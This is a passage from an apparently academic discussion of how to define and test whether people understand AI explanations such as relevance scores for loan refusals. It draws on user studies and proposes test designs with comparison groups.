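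Leue and colleagues' definition refers to a target group instead of each individual, which avoids some of this variation. But it does not specify how much of the group must understand. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 45% of participants could predict at least 16 of 20 classifications with the help of fully correct highlights. A regulator could reasonably consider that too few, while a researcher could point out that the group as a whole did better than chance.

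The definitions also have to specify which ability counts as understanding. Leue and colleagues require only one or several related abilities, so the nine people who predicted well but described the wrong pattern could count as having understood. They would fail a definition that required them to state the rule. Correct predictions may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether to apply again, but an auditor who has to justify a finding of discrimination also needs to know the rule.

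Based on their results, Xuan and colleagues recommend that tests also include questions the explanation cannot answer. For example, a person might correctly read "Missed payments: −20" but wrongly conclude from a negative score for income that a raise would do harm. A test that asks only about what the scores show would count this as a success and miss the false conclusion.

Asking recipients whether they understood does not adequately replace any of these tests. The experiments also give no reason to reject a list of scores under definitions that leave out the recipient, because the fully correct highlights were still correct when participants learned nothing from them.

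To show that its relevance scores explain refusals in the stricter sense, a lender would have to test them on people like its applicants and include a comparison group that received only the refusal. It could ask both groups whether the recorded details were right, what change would have been enough for approval, and what effect a higher income would have. It could accept "cannot tell" when the list of scores does not contain the answer.
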